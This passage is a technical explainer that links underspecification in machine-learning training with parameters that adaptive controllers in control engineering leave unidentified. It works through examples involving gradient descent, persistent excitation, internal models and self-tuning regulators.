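# Underspecification in machine learning and unidentified parameters in adaptive control

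## What do "unidentified" and "underspecified" mean?

A parameter is unidentified when two or more of its values fit the data equally well. A training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model, is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on unseen data of the same kind as the training data. "Unidentified" is a term from statistics and control engineering, while "underspecified" took on its present meaning in machine learning in 2020. In both cases, the parameter values or models that fit the existing data may lead to different predictions about future data.

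### Controllers and the signals they face

Control engineers build devices that keep some quantity at a desired value despite outside disturbances. They call the system being controlled the plant. They model the source of the disturbances, or of a moving target the plant must follow, as a second dynamical system called the exosystem. The regulation error, $e(t)$, is the difference between the actual and desired output, and regulation means driving it to zero over time. In cruise control, the car is the plant, the slope of the road is the disturbance, and the error is the difference between the car's speed and the speed the driver set.

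An exosystem represents a family of signals. In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) write it as a fixed equation $\dot w = s(w)$ with a free initial state. If the equation is $\dot w = 0$, the solutions are all the constants, which can represent a hill of any steady gradient. If it is $\dot w_1 = w_2,\ \dot w_2 = -\omega^2 w_1$, the solutions are all the sine waves of frequency $\omega$, with any amplitude and phase. The controller has to bring the error to zero for every signal in the family.

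To do so, the controller normally needs an internal model. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2014) describes this as a part that can reproduce the exosystem's behaviour. For constant signals, an integrator is enough. It keeps a running total of the error, $\dot\eta = e$. While the car is too slow on the hill, the total grows and the throttle opens with it. Once the error reaches zero, the total stays at the value that holds the car's speed. The controller finds this value without being given the slope of the hill. For a sine wave, the corresponding part is an oscillator of the same frequency.

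In the 1970s, Francis and Wonham turned this into a theorem for linear systems, called the internal model principle. Under this principle, a controller that still drives the error to zero when the plant's properties change must use feedback of that error and contain an internal model of the exosystem.

Without some condition like the one about a changing plant, there is a trivial counterexample, as Bin and colleagues point out. A system whose output stays at the desired value whatever its input regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, also gives a version that assumes error feedback from the start and derives the internal model from perfect regulation, under technical conditions on stability and on how the controller couples to the exosystem. These results use "model" in a weak sense. An integrator models the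 hill only in the sense that it can output any constant. Wonham calls what the principle captures a primitive "intelligence" and leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

Adaptation comes in when the engineer does not know the exosystem. An integrator needs no calibration, a point that Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, offer in explanation of its success in industry. An oscillator needs the right frequency. An adaptive controller has adjustable numbers in place of the unknown ones and changes them as it runs, using the errors it observes. *Data-Driven Adaptive Output Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems* (2025) has a concrete case, an internal model of the form

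$$\dot\eta = \Phi(\theta)\eta + Ge,$$

where the vector $\theta$ fills the last row of the matrix $\Phi$. For a single sine wave $\theta$ has two entries, and the matching value is $\theta^* = (\omega^2, 0)$. An engineer who knew $\omega$ would simply set $\theta = \theta^*$ and stop.

An adaptive controller can succeed without finding $\theta^*$. Zha and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems*, prove this for a broad class of plants, with unknown constants in both the plant and the exosystem. Their controller achieves exact regulation, and the proof doesn't require the parameter estimates to converge. It also doesn't require persistent excitation, the condition that the signals reaching the parameters keep varying in every direction of parameter space. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*,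 state that without this condition the error can go to zero while the parameters settle on wrong values, and they argue that the same thing happens when gradient descent trains a neural network.

### Training, testing and the random seed

In the simplest kind of machine learning, the engineer has a model with adjustable weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input with its right answer. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the examples. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the examples are assumed to be drawn.

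A model could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so the engineer keeps some examples out of training and scores the finished model on those. This score, called held-out performance, is a good estimate of how well the model will do on new examples from the same distribution, but not on examples from other distributions. For instance, photographs from a camera that contributed nothing to the training set are out of distribution, so a held-out score does not show how well the model will do on them.

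Training also involves arbitrary choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A random seed determines these choices. Two runs that differ only in the seed use the same data, architecture and optimiser.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) build on this setting in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return "many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". A predictor is a trained model viewed as a rule from inputs to outputs. Let $\mathcal F$ be all the predictors the architecture can express, and let $R(f)$ be the expected error of $f$ on the training distribution. The near-optimal set $\mathcal F^*$ contains every $f$ whose $R(f)$ is about as low as any in $\mathcal F$. A held-out test can show that a model belongs to $\mathcal F^*$ but not which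 member it is.

This matters because the engineer usually cares about more than $R(f)$, and also wants the model to ignore irrelevant features, or to work equally well for different groups of patients. D’Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. The seed may determine whether a model meets the requirements that the pipeline does not enforce, and in their experiments with real networks it often did.

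### Identifiable relative to what?

*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard statistical definition of identifiability. Each parameter value $\theta$ implies a probability distribution $\mathcal P_\theta$ over the data an experiment might produce. The model is identifiable for that experiment if different values of $\theta$ always imply different distributions. If $\theta_1 \neq \theta_2$ but $\mathcal P_{\theta_1} = \mathcal P_{\theta_2}$, no analysis of the data can distinguish the two values.

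So a claim that a parameter is identifiable is incomplete unless it specifies the candidate models and the available data. Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues separate these two requirements in *Identification and the information matrix*. A model structure is identifiable in their strict sense if no two parameter values give the same predictor. Data are informative if they can distinguish any two predictors in the chosen set. An engineer needs both conditions to determine a single parameter value, and either can fail while the other holds.

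In the model $\theta_1 \exp(\theta_2 x + \theta_3)$, an example from Preston and colleagues, doubling $\theta_1$ and subtracting $\ln 2$ from $\theta_3$ leaves the output unchanged at every $x$. Because this follows from the model's structure, no measurement of the output can recover $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ separately. This is harmless for prediction, since the rival values always give the same output. When the problem is instead uninformative data, the rival values imply different behaviour under some conditions, but the experiment did not test those conditions.

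*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) explains that whether a parameter is identifiable depends on the available measurements, the known inputs and the assumptions about initial conditions, as well as the model equations. It separates this question, which assumes perfect, noise-free observations, from the practical question of how precisely a finite, noisy sample can determine the parameter's value. More data of the same kind help with noise, but they can't determine a parameter that the measurement scheme leaves open in principle.

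### An example with two weights

Suppose the truth is $y = 2x_1$. A second input, $x_2$, has no influence on $y$ but happens to equal $x_1$ throughout the training data. The model is $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. On the training data, this simplifies to $\hat y = (w_1 + w_2)x_1$, so every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. There are infinitely many such pairs, including the true weights $(2, 0)$ and incorrect ones such as $(1, 1)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(50, -48)$.

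Which of them does training find? Write $s$ for the sum of the squared values of $x_1$ in the training set. Half the total squared error is then

$$L = \tfrac{s}{2}\,(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2,$$

and its slope is the same in both weights, $s(w_1 + w_2 - 2)$. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to $w_1$ as to $w_2$. The sum moves to 2 and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. A run that starts at $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$. A run that starts at $(3,0)$ begins with a sum that is too large by 1, takes half of that off each weight, and ends at $(2.5, -0.5)$. This is an instance of a general result in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018): for linear models with a loss of this kind, gradient descent that reaches zero error stops at the perfect fit closest to where it began.

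| Weights | How obtained | Output for input (3, 3) | Output for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | start at (0, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (2.5, −0.5) | start at (3, 0) | 6 | 2.5 |
| (2, 0) | the truth | 6 | 2 |

Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so they also have $x_2 = x_1$, and all three rows score perfectly on them, however many we use. On the input $(1,0)$, the two trained models predict 1 and 2.5, but the right answer is 2.

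In Preston and colleagues' terms, the information matrix, which measures how much the data constrain each direction in parameter space, has a zero eigenvalue here. The corresponding direction is $(1,-1)$, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no training output. The data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but leave the difference $w_1 - w_2$ unidentified. The difference affects a prediction only through $x_1 - x_2$, which was zero in every training example. A single example with $x_1 \neq x_2$ would determine both weights.

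Changing the set of candidate models can also determine the parameters, though not always correctly. If the engineer requires $w_2 = 0$, only $(2,0)$ fits the data. If the engineer instead requires $w_1 = w_2$, only $(1,1)$ fits, and it is wrong. Gevers and colleagues note that data are informative with respect to a set of models, and the true system may lie outside that set. An identifiable value is unique among the candidates but may not be the true one.

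Without such a restriction, the choice depends on inductive bias, which is whatever tilts a learning procedure towards one of the solutions that fit. This includes the starting point and the way the engineer writes the weights, a theme of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. If the engineer writes each weight as the square of another number and trains that number instead, small steps of gradient descent preserve the ratio of the weights instead of their difference. From a start at $(0.03, 0.01)$, the ordinary version ends at $(1.01, 0.99)$ and the squared version at $(1.5, 0.5)$. The two versions have the same data, the same start and the same model class near the solution, but on the input $(1,0)$ the ordinary version outputs 1.01 and the squared version 1.5.

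### A different fault: conflict between training and deployment

Models also fail in deployment for an older and better-known reason, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. Sometimes the training data have a different structure from the deployment data, so the best predictor for one is a bad predictor for the other. In a modified version of the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently in training and $y = x_1 + x_2$, but in deployment $y = 2x_1$. The training data now identify the weights completely, so every run ends at $(1,1)$ wherever it starts. On the input $(1,0)$, every run predicts 1, but the correct value in deployment is 2.

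That is the same wrong answer as in the first row of the table, but the remedy is different. Under structural conflict, no predictor in the near-optimal set $\mathcal F^*$ performs well in deployment, so the engineer must give up some training performance or get other data. In the original example, $\mathcal F^*$ contained the right predictor, $(2,0)$. An extra requirement could have selected it without reducing held-out performance, but the pipeline didn't include one.

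Agreement between runs does not distinguish the two faults. If the engineer always starts from $(0,0)$, the original pipeline returns $(1,1)$ every time, which looks as if the data determined the answer when the procedure did. Disagreement is more informative. If runs that differ only in the seed score similarly on held-out data but give different outputs for the input $(1,0)$, the training data cannot have determined the output for that input.

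When a controller's error has gone to zero, or a network has an excellent held-out score, the engineer has something like one row of that table but doesn't know which one. What can we conclude from success on the data so far about the system's parameters, and about how it will behave on data it hasn't encountered?

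## How can an adaptive controller succeed with wrong parameters?

An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters only in response to error, so it stops adjusting them once the error is zero, whether or not they have reached their true values. A controller with two adjustable gains is simple enough to work through step by step.

### Two gains and their update law

Take the plant $\dot y = y + u$, where $y$ is the output and $u$ is the input that the controller supplies. With no input, any small deviation of $y$ from zero grows exponentially. The engineer wants $y$ to respond to a reference signal $r(t)$ as the stable system $\dot y_m = -2y_m + 2r$ would, so the desired output is $y_m$ and the error is $e = y - y_m$. The controller is $u = pr + qy$, with adjustable gains $p$ and $q$. Substituting it into the plant gives

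$$\dot y = (1+q)\,y + p\,r,$$

which is the same equation as the target's when $p = 2$ and $q = -3$. The engineer does not know the plant, so the controller starts from a guess.

Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, analyse controllers of this kind. Each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus the error times the signal that the parameter multiplies. Here that means

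$$\dot p = -e\,r, \qquad \dot q = -e\,y.$$

If the output is too high while $r$ is positive, for example, $p$ falls and the reference contributes less to the input.

To see why the error goes to zero, subtract the target's equation from the plant's:

$$\dot e = -2e + (p-2)\,r + (q+3)\,y.$$

Then look for a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that never increases while the system runs. A suitable one is

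$$V = \tfrac12\left[e^2 + (p-2)^2 + (q+3)^2\right].$$

We choose the update law so that the terms containing the gain errors cancel when we differentiate $V$, which leaves $\dot V = -2e^2$. So $V$ never exceeds its initial value, and the error and both gains stay bounded. The integral of $2e^2$ over all time is therefore at most $V(0)$. Because the reference is bounded, the error can't change arbitrarily fast, so it must converge to zero for this integral to be finite. The argument works for every bounded reference and every starting guess.

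But $\dot V$ contains no term in $p-2$ or $q+3$, so $V$ falls only while there is error. Once the error is gone, $V$ may still be positive because the gains are wrong. In an extreme case, let $r = 1$, with $y$ and $y_m$ both starting at 1 and the gains starting at $p = 1$, $q = -2$. Then $\dot y = -1 + 1 = 0$, so the error stays at zero, the gains never change, and $V$ stays at 1.

### A line of gains that all give zero error

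Under the constant reference $r = 1$, the target settles at 1. With fixed gains, the plant settles at $-p/(1+q)$ if $q < -1$; otherwise the loop is unstable. The gains that give zero error therefore lie on the line $p + q = -1$, which includes $(1,-2)$ and $(2,-3)$. On this line the loop equation is $\dot y = -py + pr$, so $p$ affects only how fast the output reaches the right value and has no effect once it is there.

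Now freeze the gains at $(1,-2)$ and change the reference to $r = \sin 2t$. After the start-up transient has died out, the plant and the target both oscillate at frequency 2. The plant's output has amplitude 0.45 and lags the reference by 63 degrees, while the target's has amplitude 0.71 and lags by 45 degrees. The difference between them is a sine wave of amplitude 0.32. For a reference $\sin \omega t$ and any stable pair on the line, the amplitude of the error is

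$$\frac{\omega\,|p-2|}{\sqrt{(p^2+\omega^2)(4+\omega^2)}}.$$

| Gains $(p, q)$ | Final error, $r = 1$ | Error amplitude, $r = \sin 2t$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.5) | 0 | 0.51 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0.32 |
| (2, −3), ideal | 0 | 0 |
| (4, −5) | 0 | 0.32 |

The formula also gives zero error at $\omega = 0$, as expected for a constant reference, and small errors for slow references. With $p = 1$ and $\omega = 0.1$, the error's amplitude is only 0.05, so a slowly varying reference is nearly as uninformative as a constant one.

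The point on the line that adaptation reaches depends largely on the difference $p-q$ after the start-up transient. During the transient, $y$ differs from $r$, so this difference can change. Afterwards, while $r = 1$ and $y$ is close to 1, the two update rates $-er$ and $-ey$ are nearly equal, so the sum $p+q$ moves towards $-1$ and the difference hardly changes. Gradient descent on two identical inputs similarly corrected the sum of the weights and left their difference unchanged.

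Boyd and Sastry's simulations show both effects. They use the plant $\dot y = -y + 2u$ and the target $\dot y_m = -3y_m + 3r$, for which the correct gains are 1.5 and −1. With the constant reference $r = 2$ and both gains starting at zero, the gains settle at 0.85 and −0.35. Starting from −0.75 and 0.75, they settle at 1.25 and −0.75. Each pair adds up to 0.5, as the correct pair does, so the output reaches the right level in both runs. The difference between the gains should be 2.5, but it ends at 1.2 in the first run and 2.0 in the second, because the transient died out after moving it only part of the way. When they replace the constant reference with $4\sin 1.5t$, the gains converge to 1.5 and −1.

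### Persistent excitation

To state what the constant reference lacks, collect the signals that the parameters multiply into a vector $w(t)$. In the two-gain example $w = (r, y)$, and the control input is $u = \theta^\top w$ with $\theta = (p, q)$. The vector $w$ is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers $\delta$ and $\alpha$ such that, for every starting time $s$,

$$\int_s^{s+\delta} w(t)\,w(t)^\top\,dt \;\succeq\; \alpha I.$$

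The matrix inequality means that for every unit vector $c$, the signals' energy in that direction, $\int (c^\top w)^2\,dt$ over the window, is at least $\alpha$. If the signals had no energy in some direction $c$, adding any multiple of $c$ to the parameters would leave the control input $u$ unchanged, so the controller could not detect the change from its measurements.

The word "persistent" means that the same $\delta$ and $\alpha$ must work for every $s$. The signal $w = (1, e^{-t})$ has energy in both directions at first, but the second component's energy fades, so no fixed $\alpha$ is small enough for all later windows. A start-up transient is not persistently exciting for the same reason.

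With $r = 1$ and the output settled, $w = (1,1)$, and the direction $(1,-1)$ has no energy. With $r = \sin 2t$ and the output following the target, $w = (\sin 2t,\ \tfrac12\sin 2t - \tfrac12\cos 2t)$. Averaging $ww^\top$ over a period gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are about 0.65 and 0.10. Both are positive, so the signals are persistently exciting. They are not equally informative in all directions, though: the best-excited combination of gains receives nearly seven times as much energy as the worst.

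Several control theorists proved in the 1970s that, for controllers of this type, the output error and the parameter error both go to zero exponentially if and only if $w$ is persistently exciting. An engineer can't check this condition in advance, because $w$ includes the plant's output, which depends on the unknown plant and on the gains that the controller is still changing. Boyd and Sastry replaced it with a condition on the reference alone.

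### Counting spectral lines

A spectral line is a sustained component of a signal at a single frequency. A constant has one line, at frequency zero. A real sine wave has two, because $\sin\omega t$ is a combination of the complex exponentials $e^{j\omega t}$ and $e^{-j\omega t}$. For a plant of order $n$, the controller has $N = 2n$ unknown parameters. By the theorem, $w$ is persistently exciting unless the spectrum of $r$ consists of fewer than $N$ lines. In the example $N = 2$, so a single sine wave has just enough lines and a constant has one too few.

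The theorem assumes that the long-run averages of $r(t)\,r(t+\tau)$ exist and don't depend on when the averaging starts. It also relies on the control scheme's assumptions that the engineer knows the plant's order and the sign of its gain, and that the plant is minimum-phase, which rules out unstable behaviour that doesn't show up in the output.

The proof starts by writing the long-run average of $ww^\top$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each spectral line. With $k < N$ lines, the sum has rank at most $k$, so some direction of the $N$-dimensional parameter space has no energy. Conversely, if the reference had at least $N$ lines and some direction still had no energy, a polynomial of degree less than $N$ would have a root at each line. The polynomial would then have to be zero everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that the plant's description has no common factors to cancel.

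When the reference has only $k < N$ spectral lines, Boyd and Sastry's Partial Convergence Theorem shows that the $N$ parameters approach an affine subspace of dimension $N - k$ (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin). This subspace contains exactly the parameter values that make the loop amplify and delay a sinusoid as the target does at each of the $k$ frequencies. At other frequencies the response may be wrong. For a second-order plant, which has four parameters, a constant reference leaves a three-dimensional set. Adding one sine wave to the constant reduces this set to a line, and two sine waves of different frequencies determine all four parameters.

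The parameters can approach the set without settling at a point in it. The speed of the updates goes to zero, but a quantity can keep slowing down without ever converging. For example, $\sin(\log(1+t))$ changes more and more slowly but keeps swinging between −1 and 1. So even when an adaptive controller's error goes to zero, its parameters may be wrong and may never stop moving.

The proof of partial convergence uses only two facts about the controller: its updates slow down, so $\dot\theta \to 0$, and its parameter error stops affecting the input, so $(\theta - \theta^*)^\top w \to 0$, where $\theta^*$ is the true value. The parameters are then nearly constant over a long window, and the average of $\big((\theta-\theta^*)^\top w\big)^2$ can be small only if the parameter error lies almost entirely in directions in which $w$ has no energy. Boyd and Sastry call these facts "nearly universal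 properties of adaptive systems", so the theorem applies well beyond the scheme they started from. They also note that the set of candidates depends only on which frequencies are present. The power at each frequency affects only how fast the parameters approach that set. In this noise-free theory, even a faint extra sine wave can therefore shrink the set, though the parameters may approach the smaller set slowly.

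Boyd and Sastry remark that convergence fails only for very special reference signals, but some of these are common in practice. They include single sine waves and constants, and a controller that holds a quantity at a fixed level has a constant reference all the time. By the theorem, almost any irregular reference can determine any number of parameters, because it has a continuous spectrum.

### Learning the frequencies of an unknown disturbance

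In output regulation, the signals come from the exosystem, which usually generates only a constant and a few sine waves, so they have few spectral lines. The unknown parameters describe the exosystem as well as the plant. *Semi-global nonlinear output regulation with adaptive internal model* (Serrani, Isidori and Marconi, 2001) treats a linear exosystem with unknown frequencies. Its controller runs a stabiliser in parallel with an internal model, and tunes the internal model until it produces the input that keeps the error at zero.

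Does the tuning find the true frequencies? In 2008 Liu, Chen and Huang, in *Parameter Convergence with an Adaptive Output Regulation Problem*, answered this for a class of nonlinear plants. Once the error is zero, the plant needs a particular input to keep it there, and in their setting that input is a sum of sine waves. Their internal model is a fixed, stable filter

$$\dot\eta = M\eta + N\xi,$$

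driven by $\xi$, which is the control input itself or a filtered version of it, depending on the plant. The engineer chooses $M$ and $N$. In the steady state the required value of $\xi$ is $\Psi\eta$, where the row vector $\Psi$ depends on the unknown frequencies. The controller uses an estimate $\hat\Psi$ in its place and updates it from the error.

Liu and colleagues first prove regulation without showing that $\hat\Psi$ is correct. All signals stay bounded, the error goes to zero, $\hat\Psi$ changes more and more slowly, and

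$$(\hat\Psi - \Psi)\,\eta \to 0.$$

Boyd and Sastry's proof relies on the same two facts. The controller ends up producing the right input because the product $\hat\Psi\eta$ is right, and $\hat\Psi$ can be wrong in any direction that $\eta$ does not excite.

They then prove that $\hat\Psi$ converges to $\Psi$ under two further conditions. One is that the internal model has minimal dimension. A sum of sine waves satisfies a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and the polynomial formed from those coefficients is called a zeroing polynomial of the signal. For $\sin 2t$ the equation is $\ddot x + 4x = 0$ and the polynomial is $s^2 + 4$. The smallest possible degree of such a polynomial, over all the signals the exosystem and plant can require, is the minimal dimension. The other condition is that every mode is present: each frequency in the general solution must have a non-zero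 amplitude in the signal that actually occurs. (The proof also assumes that the exosystem's signal is periodic, but the authors indicate how to remove this.)

Counting polynomial roots again shows why the conditions are needed. Suppose the signal has $s$ spectral lines and the internal model has dimension $s$. A direction without energy would correspond to a non-zero polynomial of degree at most $s-1$ with $s$ distinct roots, which cannot exist. If the internal model has a larger dimension $\hat s > s$, the polynomial can have degree up to $\hat s - 1$, so it can have all $s$ roots without being zero. If a mode is absent from the signal, the polynomial needs one fewer root, so a direction without energy can exist even in a model of minimal size. Liu and colleagues therefore call both conditions, a minimal internal model and a signal containing every mode, indispensable.

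Working out the minimal dimension can take some care. In their worked example the exosystem generates a sine wave of a single unknown frequency $\sigma$, which suggests a second-order internal model. But the plant contains a cubic term, and cubing a sine wave creates a component at three times the frequency. The required input then has frequencies $\sigma$ and $3\sigma$, with the zeroing polynomial

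$$s^4 + 10\sigma^2 s^2 + 9\sigma^4 = (s^2+\sigma^2)(s^2+9\sigma^2),$$

so the minimal dimension is four. The amplitude at $3\sigma$ is proportional to the coefficient of the cubic term. If that coefficient were zero, the same fourth-order model would be too large and would lose the guarantee of convergence. Whether the controller can identify its parameters thus depends on a property of the plant as well as on the disturbance.

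### The free quadratic factor

What is left undetermined when the internal model is too large? Consider an internal model of the form $\dot\eta = \Phi(\theta)\eta + Ge$, now with four adjustable entries, and a linear plant with the disturbance $\sin 2t$. The model's characteristic polynomial, whose roots give the signals it can generate on its own, is

$$s^4 + \theta_4 s^3 + \theta_3 s^2 + \theta_2 s + \theta_1.$$

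To cancel $\sin 2t$, the model must be able to generate it, which requires the polynomial to contain the factor $s^2 + 4$. The remaining factor can be any quadratic, $s^2 + as + b$. Multiplying out gives

$$\theta = (4b,\ 4a,\ b+4,\ a).$$

So the disturbance imposes two conditions, $\theta_1 = 4(\theta_3 - 4)$ and $\theta_2 = 4\theta_4$, and the values that satisfy both form a plane. Its dimension is $4 - 2 = 2$, as four parameters and two spectral lines would suggest. Liu and colleagues' vector $\Psi$ encodes the same four coefficients in different coordinates, so it also has two degrees of freedom.

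| Free factor | $\theta$ | Cancels $\sin 2t$ | Cancels an added $\sin 3t$ | Cancels an added constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s^2 + 9$ | (36, 0, 13, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| $s^2 + 25$ | (100, 0, 29, 0) | yes | no | no |
| $s^2 + s$ | (0, 4, 4, 1) | yes | no | yes |

The table assumes that $\theta$ is frozen, that the rest of the controller keeps the loop stable in every row, and that the plant does not block the relevant frequencies. Under $\sin 2t$ alone, all three controllers have zero final error. Their internal models share the correct factor $s^2 + 4$ and differ only in a component that the disturbance has never tested. Regulation therefore shows that the internal model includes an oscillator of frequency 2, but not what else it includes.

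An engineer may have good reason to build a model that is too large. He and Huang (2026), in *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection*, point out that in practice it takes a lot of work to find out how many frequencies a disturbance has and what they are. A spare quadratic factor lets the controller handle a second sine wave if one appears. Until then, the spare factor is unidentified, so a designer who includes it can't also guarantee that the signals already present will determine every parameter.

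### Recent designs that do not identify their parameters

Control theorists have continued to extend adaptive regulation without identification to more systems. He and Huang consider a nonlinear plant with known equations, which may depend explicitly on time. The disturbance is a constant plus finitely many sine waves, all with unknown amplitudes, frequencies and phases. Their controller includes an observer that estimates the disturbance as it acts. The estimate has the form $\hat d = -\mathcal M(\hat\varrho)\,\theta$, where $\mathcal M(\hat\varrho)$ is a matrix of filtered signals and $\theta$ is the vector of adjustable parameters.

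The disturbance estimate $\hat d$ provably converges to the true disturbance from any starting point, even without persistent excitation. If the signals are persistently exciting, $\theta$ also converges to its true value, and both errors shrink exponentially. An internal model above the minimal order may lose this excitation, but $\hat d$ still converges. So a controller can match the disturbance exactly at each moment and still have the wrong parameters for the equation that generates it. Excitation is still useful to an engineer who has no interest in $\theta$, because without it the theorem guarantees convergence but not an exponential rate.

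The regulator of Zha and Zhang, which likewise needs no excitation, also covers plants whose coefficients vary with time. One of their examples is

$$\dot y = -y + (2 + \mu + \sin t)\,u,$$

where $\mu$ is an unknown constant between −½ and ½ and the output must follow an unknown constant $w$. The input that holds the error at zero is $u^\star = w/(2+\mu+\sin t)$. No fixed, finite-dimensional linear internal model can reproduce this whole family of inputs. But $u^\star$ satisfies

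$$(2+\mu+\sin t)\,\dot u^\star + (\cos t)\,u^\star = 0,$$

and here $\mu$ enters linearly, so an adaptive controller can put an adjustable number in its place.

Their result on exact regulation depends on several assumptions. The engineer must know the plant's relative degree (how many times one has to differentiate the output before the input appears), the sign of the input gain, and a bounded set that contains the unknown constants. The plant's internal motion must die out by itself when the output is held at zero. The required input must obey a differential equation like the one above, with known functions of time weighted by unknown constants, and the feedback gain must be large enough. Under these conditions, the internal model's output approaches $u^\star$. The proof follows the pattern of the two-gain example. A Lyapunov-type function adds a squared parameter error to squared errors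 in the loop, and the update law cancels the cross term, which leaves no term that would force the parameter error down.

When the adjustable model can't reproduce $u^\star$ perfectly, they give the update law a dead zone, a band of small errors within which the parameters don't change. If the band is wide enough for the model's inaccuracy, the error eventually stays within it or approaches its edge. Adaptation stops once the error is within the chosen tolerance, and whatever parameter values the controller has then are good enough for the task.

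Zha and Zhang also observe that, for plants of relative degree one, raising the feedback gain can make the error arbitrarily small even if the internal model does not reproduce $u^\star$ or is absent from the control law. For example, suppose a constant disturbance $d$ is added to the plant $\dot y = y + u$, and the feedback $u = -ky$ is used to hold the output at zero. The output settles at $d/(k-1)$, which is one per cent of $d$ when $k = 101$. This controller has no integrator or other component that could generate the required constant by itself. A very small error is therefore much weaker evidence of an internal model than an error that goes exactly to zero while the disturbance and the plant's properties vary.

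Some proofs of adaptive regulation do assume excitation. In *A New Approach to Adaptive Nonlinear Regulation*, Delli Priscoli, Marconi and Isidori allow nonlinear internal models and a broader class of plants than Serrani and colleagues, but they assume that the signals multiplying the parameter errors are linearly independent over time. They use this assumption to prove that the parameter errors vanish in the long run, and derive regulation from that. *Data-Driven Adaptive Output Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems*, in which the engineer has no equations for the plant or the exosystem, requires sufficiently varied data from a prior experiment on the plant and further excitation while the controller runs. These conditions are sufficient, so regulation might still succeed when they fail. But success with wrong parameters is a provable property of particular designs, and nobody should assume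 it of adaptive control in general.

A controller can also work without an update law. Wang, Guay and Braatz (2026), in *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation*, construct a filter and use a fixed nonlinear formula to compute the required steady-state signal from its state. They present this as an improvement on adaptive designs, which may be less robust because the derivatives of their Lyapunov functions are only non-positive, like $\dot V = -2e^2$ above. In the new design, both the estimation error and the tracking error converge. But they assume that every mode has a non-zero amplitude, which is one of the two conditions that Liu and colleagues needed for parameter convergence. They describe it as a mild condition that avoids singularities. A randomly chosen initial state of the exosystem would normally satisfy it, though it also excludes the case in which part of the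 model goes unexercised.

In *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems*, Li and Weiss (2026) take the opposite approach by making identification part of the controller's task. They assume a known linear plant, random noise in both the plant and the measurements, and an exosystem with an unknown number of frequencies within a known band. From the measured error and the control input, the controller computes a signal that the input does not affect. It finds the peaks in this signal's frequency spectrum over successive blocks of time, each twice as long as the last. The estimated number of frequencies is eventually correct with probability one, and the estimated values converge to the true ones. The controller then resizes its internal model to match, which avoids the surplus factor.

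Even this procedure recovers only the active frequencies. If the exosystem could generate a sine wave of frequency 3 but its initial state doesn't excite that wave, or if the wave never reaches the error, the measurements contain no information about it. Li and Weiss note that regulating the given signal doesn't require the missing frequency, and their controller doesn't account for it.

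## When does a wrong parameter begin to matter?

The controllers described so far can drive the error to zero because nothing random acts on the plant. With random noise, the output never stops moving, so the engineer tries to keep an average cost low instead. A wrong parameter may leave this cost at its minimum or raise it permanently. It may also do no visible harm for a long time and then make the loop unstable.

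Much of the theory concerns self-tuning regulators. At each step, these regulators estimate the plant's parameters from the data so far, then apply the control law that would be best if the estimates were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence.

### A biased estimate that gives the best control

Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, works through a first-order plant of the form

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} + c\,\varepsilon_t,$$

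where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent random shocks and $|c|<1$. The aim is to minimise the variance of the output. Take $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.3$. The shock $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ arrives after the regulator has chosen $u_t$, so no controller can cancel it. The law $u_t = -0.8\,y_t$ cancels everything else and leaves $y_t = \varepsilon_t$, which is the best possible result.

The regulator fits a simpler model, $y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + u_t$ plus independent noise, by least squares, and applies $u_t = -\hat\alpha y_t$. Because the model leaves out the term $c\,\varepsilon_t$, the estimate $\hat\alpha$ is biased and does not approach the true value of $a$, 0.5. To see where it goes, note that least squares makes the prediction errors uncorrelated with $y_t$. The predicted next output is always zero under this control law, so the prediction error is $y_{t+1}$ itself. If the estimate converges,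 successive outputs must therefore be uncorrelated. With $\varphi = 0.5 - \hat\alpha$, their correlation is proportional to

$$(\varphi + 0.3)(1 + 0.3\varphi),$$

which is zero for a stable loop only at $\varphi = -0.3$. So $\hat\alpha$ settles at 0.8, the best gain. If the regulator had used the true value 0.5 instead, the output would have been $\varepsilon_{t+1} + 0.3\,\varepsilon_t$, with a variance 9 per cent higher. The bias in the estimate exactly compensates for the missing noise term.

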